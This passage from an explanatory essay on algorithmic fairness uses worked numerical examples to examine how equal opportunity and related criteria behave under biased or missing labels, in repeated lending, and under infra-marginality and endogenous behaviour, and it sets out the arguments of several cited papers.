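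They also reject demographic parity, which makes sense if people are missing from the data. If half of each group are positives, prediction is perfect, and half of B's positives never reach the data, the best rule appears to accept half of A but only a third of B. Mislabelling removes nobody, so it leaves selection rates unchanged. In the 160-place example, demographic parity picks the same people as equal opportunity. Sharma and Deshpande derive conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best rule. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a simulation of a bank that trains its model on a biased measure of the true outcome. The only two remedies that worked were leaving group membership out of the data and enforcing demographic parity after training.

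### When the constraint does not help

When base rates differ, equal opportunity still leads to the selection it would produce with perfect records if positives are missing at random, but that selection may not be the most precise. In the earlier training course example, 100 places go to groups A and B, with base rates of 60% and 48%. If the records show only 40% of B's positives, a common threshold selects 100 people from A, with a true precision of 72%. Equal opportunity selects 60 from A and 40 from B, also with a true precision of 72%, although its recorded precision is 57.6%, compared with 72% for the common threshold. With correct records, a common threshold would reach a precision of 80%.

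Errors that depend on a person's features can cancel the benefit even when base rates are equal. Suppose that, in the 160-place example, the records show only 25% of the positives in B's better half but 75% of those in its weaker half. The better half then scores 0.2 and the weaker half 0.3, so the selector ranks them in the wrong order. Equal opportunity selects 75 people from A and 85 from B, including all of B's weaker half. The recorded true-positive rate is 62.5% in both groups, but the real rate in B is 37.5%. True precision is 60%, the same as with a common threshold.

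Records can also contain false positives, such as wrongful arrests. Sharma and Deshpande show that the recorded true-positive rate is then a mixture:

recorded TPR = g × true TPR + (1 − g) × true FPR,

where g is the share of recorded positives who are genuine. Suppose the records show all of B's positives but also label half of its negatives as positives. B's people then score 0.9 and 0.7. A common threshold still selects the best 80 people from each group, with a true precision of 80%. But B's recorded true-positive rate for that selection is 56% instead of 67%, so equal opportunity moves about eight more places to B. True precision falls to 78%, and the real true-positive rates, which were equal, move apart.

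### Outcomes seen only after selection

A lender knows the outcomes only of people it accepted. If it measures equal opportunity using only those people, the true-positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out that the measured gap between groups is therefore always zero, whatever the real gap is.

The lender could use a model to predict how refused applicants would have done, but errors in those predictions distort the gap as well. In the loan example, the lender approved 28 of 40 orange repayers and 8 of 20 blue ones, so it refused 12 applicants in each group who would have repaid. If the model correctly identifies all 12 in the orange group but only 4 in the blue group, the estimated true-positive rates are 70% (28 of 40) and 67% (8 of 12). The gap then appears to be 3 points, although the true rates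 are 70% and 40%.

These outcomes are also unlikely to be missing at random, because the lender's past decisions depended on applicants' features. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the model's error among refused applicants using everyone accepted under any earlier policy, giving more weight to people who resemble those now refused. This works badly if earlier policies almost never accepted such people, so their algorithm also encourages the lender to accept some applicants it would otherwise refuse. In simulations partly based on real data, the algorithm was about as fair and performed about as well as a method given every true outcome.

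### Reweighting the records

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, try to undo the bias by changing how much each record counts in training. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness requirement, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as possible for a given amount of bias. Under these assumptions, training on suitably weighted records is the same as training on the true labels, though with a slightly different mix of people.

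The algorithm finds the weights with a train-and-check loop like the one in constrained learning. If a group's rate is too low, the algorithm gives more weight to that group's recorded positives and less to its recorded negatives.

Random misses do not quite fit this assumption. To restore the true odds in the 160-place example, B's recorded positives would need a weight of 9.3 in its better half and 3.8 in its weaker half. But selection depends only on the ranking, and any single weight between about 1.6 and 22 for B's positives puts the right 160 people at the top. Blum and Stangl's simpler version of reweighting chooses the weight that makes B's share of positives match A's. Here that weight is about 5.2, which is within the range.

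Their version can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabelled. Suppose B has 100 positives and 300 negatives, all perfectly predictable. If 200 negatives are missing and 50 positives are recorded as negatives, the data show 50 positives among the remaining 200 people. This 25% share matches B's true share, so reweighting changes nothing, even though half of B's real positives are labelled as negatives.

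Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five standard datasets. These are the results for equal opportunity, where the violation measures how far groups' true-positive rates are from the overall rate.

| Dataset | Error, no constraint | Error, reweighted | Violation, no constraint | Violation, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 9.5% | 0.145 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 31.5% | 33.6% | 0.237 | 0.077 |
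| Communities and crime | 11.6% | 26.9% | 0.551 | 0.083 |
| German credit | 24.9% | 25.5% | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| Adult | 14.2% | 14.5% | 0.120 | 0.009 |

Error measured against the recorded labels rose in all five. If those labels are biased, as the method assumes, the table cannot show whether the predictions became better or worse.

A sixth experiment did have true labels. Jiang and Nachum took a large set of handwritten digits and relabelled a random 20% of the training images as "2". They required the model to predict "2" for 10% of images, the correct share. Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% without the requirement, 96.2% with reweighting and 97.9% for a model trained on correct labels. However, the errors were artificial, and the requirement was closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity.

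### Tests on real labelling errors

One small dataset contains both biased human judgments and actual exam results for 856 students. In 2023, Lenders and Calders primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to predict from the students' details who would pass.

*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) trained models on those predictions using ten fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the human predictions but more accurate when scored against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased human predictions did worse on the exam results. The reversal in accuracy matches the reversal in precision in the 160-place example.

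*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used the same students to test a method that builds explicit assumptions about the errors into training, such as the chance that a labeller fails a boy who would pass. The method beat other fairness methods on the F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, when predictions were checked against exam results. The other methods wrongly appeared better if the biased labels were used for the check instead. The experiment assumed the error rates were known. Versions with simpler assumptions did even better, perhaps because only 149 students failed, too few to estimate every error rate well.

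Adriaensen and colleagues also used celebrity photographs with corrected labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Errors in the original labels were related to whether the person was smiling, whether they had high cheekbones and whether the photo was blurry. Accounting for all three worked much better than accounting for any one. At least in this dataset, errors depended on features, contrary to Blum and Stangl's assumption.

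These tests do not measure how equal opportunity affects precision when the number of places is fixed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) does measure true-positive rates, but with artificial errors. It finds that relabelling a disadvantaged group's positives as negatives in the training data widens the gap in those rates much more than including fewer of the group's members does.

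### Checking the records

A selector can't tell from the records alone whether B has few positives or many unrecorded ones. Adriaensen and colleagues warn that learning the error rates and the model together from biased labels has no unique solution. They suggest estimating the error rates from a small subset with both biased and correct labels.

In the 160-place example, the selector could recheck 50 people from each half of B. It would find about 60 positives, about 22 of them recorded as positive. The share of positives that the records capture would therefore be between roughly 25% and 50%, well below the 75% at which equal opportunity stops helping. Comparing the two halves would reveal a difference in this share as large as 25% versus 75%, but not one as small as 35% versus 45%. The recheck would also reveal people wrongly recorded as positive. If outcomes are missing because the selector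 refused people, it has to accept a few of them at random to learn their outcomes.

Sometimes no better measure exists, as with crimes that never lead to an arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that practitioners often use outcomes less prone to error, such as arrests for violent crime. They argue that fairness requirements cannot generally correct for biased records.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, instead calculate how many hidden positives it would take to overturn a conclusion. If the records miss h positives in a group and contain no false ones, the true rates must satisfy

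recorded true positives / (recorded positives + h) ≤ TPR ≤ (recorded true positives + h) / (recorded positives + h)

recorded precision ≤ precision ≤ (recorded true positives + h) / people selected.

If only 10 of B's 160 people are hidden positives, selecting B's best 80 could give a true-positive rate from 52% to 74% and a precision from 30% to 42.5%. The ranges are wide because the hidden positives could all be among the selected or all among the rejected.

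Fogliato and colleagues applied these limits to COMPAS, counting reoffenders as positives and a high-risk label as selection. They assumed that black defendants' records were complete and that white defendants reoffended at the same rate, which would mean that 12% of white defendants reoffended without being recorded. For most ways of dividing those people between high-risk and low-risk labels, the racial gaps in precision and error rates would be larger than those calculated from the records.

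## Who bears the cost of lower precision

When a lender's precision falls, a larger share of its loans default. The lender loses money, and the borrowers who default damage their credit records, which makes their next loan harder to get. If equal opportunity adds many loans that default in a disadvantaged group, that group could be worse off.

### When a default hurts the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study this with a model of a single round of lending. A person's credit score determines their chance of repaying. Borrowers who repay gain c₊ points, borrowers who default lose c₋ points, and people who get no loan keep the score they had. For each group,

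change in mean score = share selected × [c₊ × precision − c₋ × (1 − precision)].

In their simulation, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 150. A group's mean score therefore rises if its members repay more than two thirds of their loans, and falls if they repay fewer.

A bank is usually stricter than this, because it loses the amount it lent on a default but earns only interest on a repayment. If a default costs it four times what a repayment earns, it lends only to people with at least a 0.8 chance of repaying. A loan to someone with a 0.7 chance loses the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score, so a group can benefit from lower precision up to a point. The table shows this for an invented group whose members' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

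| Lowest chance of repaying accepted | Share given loans | TPR | Precision | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 36% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 0.67 | 33% | 56% | 83% | +12.5 |
| 0.53 | 47% | 72% | 77% | +10.5 |
| 0.33 | 67% | 89% | 67% | 0 |
| 0.20 | 80% | 96% | 60% | −12.0 |

Liu and colleagues prove that a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's mean score if it is stricter than the borrower's break-even point, but requiring equal opportunity can lower it. If the group in the table is a small minority, the bank hardly changes its lending to the majority and moves the minority's threshold until the true-positive rates match. The minority's mean score then rises more than it would without the requirement if the majority's true-positive rate is between 36% and 72%. Between 72% and 89% it still rises, but by less than it would without the requirement. At 89% it does not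 change, and above that it falls. If the minority is larger, the bank closes more of the gap by refusing people in the majority, so the minority's threshold falls less.

Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Take two groups of 100 people. In the poorer group, 20 people have a 0.9 chance of repaying and 80 have a 0.05 chance. In the richer group, 50 have a 0.9 chance and 50 have a 0.7 chance. With a threshold of 0.8, the bank lends to 20% of the poorer group and 50% of the richer one, but the true-positive rate is 82% in the poorer group and 56% in the richer one. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the rates is to refuse about six of the 20 borrowers in the poorer group. That group's mean score then rises by about 7 points instead of 10.5. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group.

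They find that neither equal opportunity nor demographic parity is better in general, since each can help a group in cases where the other harms it. But if the groups' score distributions have the same shape and one is lower, equal opportunity is the more cautious of the two. Under mild further conditions, it then raises the lower-scoring group's mean score whenever demographic parity does, and sometimes when demographic parity would reduce it.

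"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" simulates lending with TransUnion credit scores for black and white borrowers, with black borrowers making up 18% of the population. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered black borrowers' mean score, while equal opportunity changed it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered it. These results are reassuring about equal opportunity, but they depend on the researchers' assumption that a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and a default removes 150. If a default removed 300 points, a group would have to repay 80% of its loans, rather than 67%, to keep its mean score from falling.

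The model also leaves out any direct harm from being refused, so wrongful refusals matter only because they let the gap between groups grow. If the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, it already lends that group too little, so a fairness requirement is more likely to help.

A regulator that knew how loans affect scores could target those effects directly. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as possible without costing the bank more than a set amount. With the point values above, the bank would lower that group's threshold to two thirds, or as close to it as that limit allowed.

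### Many rounds of lending

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, extend almost the same model to repeated rounds. Their fairness requirement limits the gap between the groups' mean scores after lending. Unlike equal opportunity, it does not constrain true-positive rates. Their price of fairness, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the selector's gain that the requirement removes in the worst case.

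In a single round, the price approaches 1 as the permitted gap shrinks to zero. Suppose two groups have the same mean score, but half of group A has a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other half has a 0.1 chance, while everyone in group B has a 0.5 chance. With the gains and losses used above, lending to the more reliable half of A raises A's mean score, but no loan can raise B's. If the bank may not open any gap, it can do no better than lend to nobody, so it loses all its profit. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can be nearly this high even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical, provided the bank avoids loans that it expects to hurt both itself and the borrower.

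Over many rounds, the bank can do much better by making every loan that it expects to raise the borrower's score, including loans that lose money at first. Successful borrowers become more reliable and eventually profitable. The early losses then matter little, the gap between the groups narrows, and the profit lost to fairness falls close to zero. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than one that maximised profit in each round.

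The proofs need generous assumptions. One version assumes that failure is already rare among the people selected and that each success cuts their chance of failing by at least two thirds. The simulation still gave good results without the second assumption. People whom a loan would probably harm never get one, so the permitted gap has to be wide enough to allow for their exclusion.

The investment policy also uses the same rule for both groups, lending to anyone above the borrower's break-even point. The result therefore supports a patient lender lowering its threshold for everyone, but it doesn't show that separate thresholds would eventually recover their cost.

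### Failed loans and unneeded help

A false positive harms the person selected more or less depending on what they are selected for. A borrower who defaults on a loan is left with debts and a worse credit record. A call from a mental-health worker to someone who would have stayed out of jail anyway mostly wastes staff time.

In the lending model, the difference depends on the penalty c₋. If it is zero, selecting more people from a group can never lower that group's average outcome, however low precision falls. Lower precision then harms the people who needed help and lost their places. In the training course with 100 places, for example, equal opportunity took places from 16 people in group A who would have passed and gave places to 8 such people in group B. A programme that can add places avoids taking them from anyone, but has to pay for the extra places from its budget.

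### Who should pay for uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues defend equal opportunity partly on the grounds that it moves the burden of uncertainty from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. Under a common threshold, people who would repay but look risky on paper are refused loans, while the lender loses only the profit it would have made from them. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve the same share of repayers in every group. If it can't tell repayers from defaulters in one group, it has to make bad loans there or turn down good ones elsewhere. Equal opportunity would have given the city with the gifted programme a reason to collect better data, since testing the children in district B would have helped it find more gifted children only under that rule.

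The selector shares the burden with the 16 people in group A who would have passed the course and with borrowers who default on loans they would not otherwise have received.

### Unequal rates from one fair threshold

Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that a gap in error rates need not come from poor information. In a small example, a lender accepts anyone with at least a 0.75 chance of repaying.

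| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 0.9 chance | 80 | 50 |
| People with a 0.7 chance | 20 | 50 |
| Expected repayers | 86 | 80 |
| Repayers who get a loan | 72 | 45 |
| True-positive rate | 84% | 56% |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |

The scores are correct and equally detailed for both groups, everyone faces the same threshold, and precision is the same. The true-positive rates still differ by more than 27 points because more of B's repayers are just below the threshold, an effect called infra-marginality.

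The lender could even raise B's true-positive rate by using less information. If it ignored whatever separates B's two halves, everyone in B would score 0.8 and get a loan. B's true-positive rate would rise to 100%, while its precision would fall to 80%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show something similar with false-positive rates in the Broward County records. Their model rated a random reoffender as higher-risk than a random non-reoffender 76% of the time among black defendants and 75% among white defendants, yet the false-positive rate was much higher for black defendants. They blurred black defendants' scores by averaging those of low-risk and high-risk people. The two false-positive rates became equal only when the model's ranking accuracy for black defendants had dropped to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

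This is a convincing argument against treating a gap in error rates as a sign of bad data, but it is weaker against the point about incentives. Garg, Kim and Reingold's theorem on refinements implies that a lender bound by equal opportunity cannot do better by discarding information, even though discarding it may narrow the gap. A real lender might buy better data or might just lend less, and neither side tests which.

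Equalising false-positive rates can also mean treating people with equal risk differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suppose that the best threshold for detaining Broward County defendants is a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equal false-positive rates would then require a threshold of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its explanation makes the direction clear.) A court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue that this can hurt both groups. White defendants face too strict a standard, and black communities suffer if the people released commit crimes there, since victims of violence usually know the offender.

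In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) measure this complaint as the share of people whose decision differs from the one they would get under a single threshold on their true probability. In the training course, equal opportunity changes 40 of 260 decisions, or 15%. In the example with 1,800 people and evenly spread scores, it changes about 6%. On simulated and real data, Biswas and colleagues found that training models to satisfy group-fairness requirements often raised this share, though the requirements they name are demographic parity and equal false discovery rates. They also warn that equalising outcomes by race may disadvantage women in the advantaged racial group.

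### Two sections of a class

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false-positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a class. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B; in section 2, those numbers are reversed. In each section, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in section 2, four of them wrongly. So 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2.

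Long says that a student in section 2 who wrongly got a B has no reason to wish they had been in section 1, because a B has a 20% chance of being wrong in either section. If nobody has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a complaint about unfair treatment between groups.

He adds that analogous arguments apply to false-negative rates, and his example confirms it. If students who get an A count as selected and those who deserve one count as positives, the true-positive rates are 90% in section 1 and 60% in section 2. The argument is therefore as strong against equal opportunity as it is against equal false-positive rates.

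Long gives the example of a cash payment for defendants at high risk of rearrest. He points out that equal false-positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, who would then receive fewer payments. In the COMPAS figures he quotes, 72% of the black defendants who reoffended had been labelled high-risk, compared with 52% of the white defendants who reoffended. If everyone with that label received a payment, requiring equal true-positive rates would also shift payments towards white defendants.

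Long's claim that the student has no reason to prefer section 1 is the weak point, because it depends on why the rates differ. If the papers in section 2 that deserve an A look weaker to the teacher, moving one of them to section 1 would leave its grade unchanged, and Long is right. But the teacher may instead take the section into account and give borderline papers a B in section 2 because Bs are more common there. The same paper would then get an A in section 1, and the student would have a good reason to complain.

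Hardt and colleagues prove that outcome records are not always enough to distinguish these two situations. They construct one case in which the best score uses group membership, or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home, and another in which it uses only income, which directly affects repayment. The scores, groups and outcomes have identical statistics in both cases, so a test based on error rates gives the same result for profiling by group as for a score that many people would consider fair. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which features the score uses and why they predict the outcome.

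Long also considers why equal error rates sound like equal opportunity. He accepts that if a selector knew exactly who was qualified but had too few places, fairness would require a lottery that gave each qualified person the same chance. But he argues that this doesn't carry over to a selector who has to guess who is qualified.

### When people respond to the rule

A better reply in defense of equal error rates comes from economics. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. In its model, people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court then sees imperfect evidence of what they did. The two groups differ in what their members stand to gain or lose, for instance because of their job prospects, but the evidence is equally reliable for both.

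Here a positive is an offender and selection is punishment. A person offends if

net gain from crime > penalty × (TPR − FPR),

because offending raises their chance of punishment only by the difference between the two rates. For example, the evidence might be strong for 70% of offenders and 10% of innocent people, mixed for 20% and 30%, and weak for the rest. A court punishes anyone who is at least 25% likely to be guilty. In a group where 40% offend, a person with mixed evidence is 31% likely to be guilty, so the court punishes them. In a group where 10% offend, the figure is 7%, and it doesn't.

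Offending then raises the chance of punishment by 60 points in the second group (from 10% to 70%) but by only 50 points in the first (from 40% to 90%). The court punishes so many innocent people in the first group that its members gain less by obeying the law. If the court punished only on strong evidence, offending would raise the chance of punishment by 60 points in both groups, and fewer people in the first group would offend. The true-positive and false-positive rates would also be equal across groups.

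Jung and colleagues prove that the crime-minimising rule in this model satisfies equalized odds, while using the same threshold on the probability of guilt for everyone generally does not minimise crime. The result needs extra conditions if the evidence about one group is better than the evidence about the other. It also applies better to judgments about what people have done than to forecasts of what they will do.

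### Facts and values in the dispute

Evidence could settle some of this. Researchers can study whether people change their behaviour in response to the selection rule, and Jung and colleagues say the choice between equal error rates and a common threshold depends crucially on this. Researchers can also measure how much a default harms the borrower, how much an unneeded offer of help harms the person who receives it, and whether selectors bound by equal opportunity collect better data.

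The argument over separate thresholds also depends partly on a factual question, whether mistakes do more harm in one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues and Long accept that different thresholds may be right if so. Long notes that pretrial detention may well be worse for black defendants and their communities. But the thresholds should then reflect the difference in harm, and such thresholds may not equalise error rates.

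Evidence can't settle whether a selector should give equal treatment to people with equal scores or to people who really are positives. The best argument for the common threshold is that a selector has only estimates to go on, and that someone rejected in favour of a lower-scoring candidate from another group can point to a specific decision that went against them.

The best argument for equal opportunity is that an estimate also depends on what the selector bothered to find out. A gifted child in district B has a 10% score only because nobody tested them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a bank that judges applicants only by postcode. Its scores are calibrated, but it refuses reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods, which they call discrimination. Their remedy is to use the most accurate estimates the available data allow. That helps when the bank already has the data. If it would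 have to pay for the data, someone still has to decide whether the bank or the applicants should bear the consequences of not having it.
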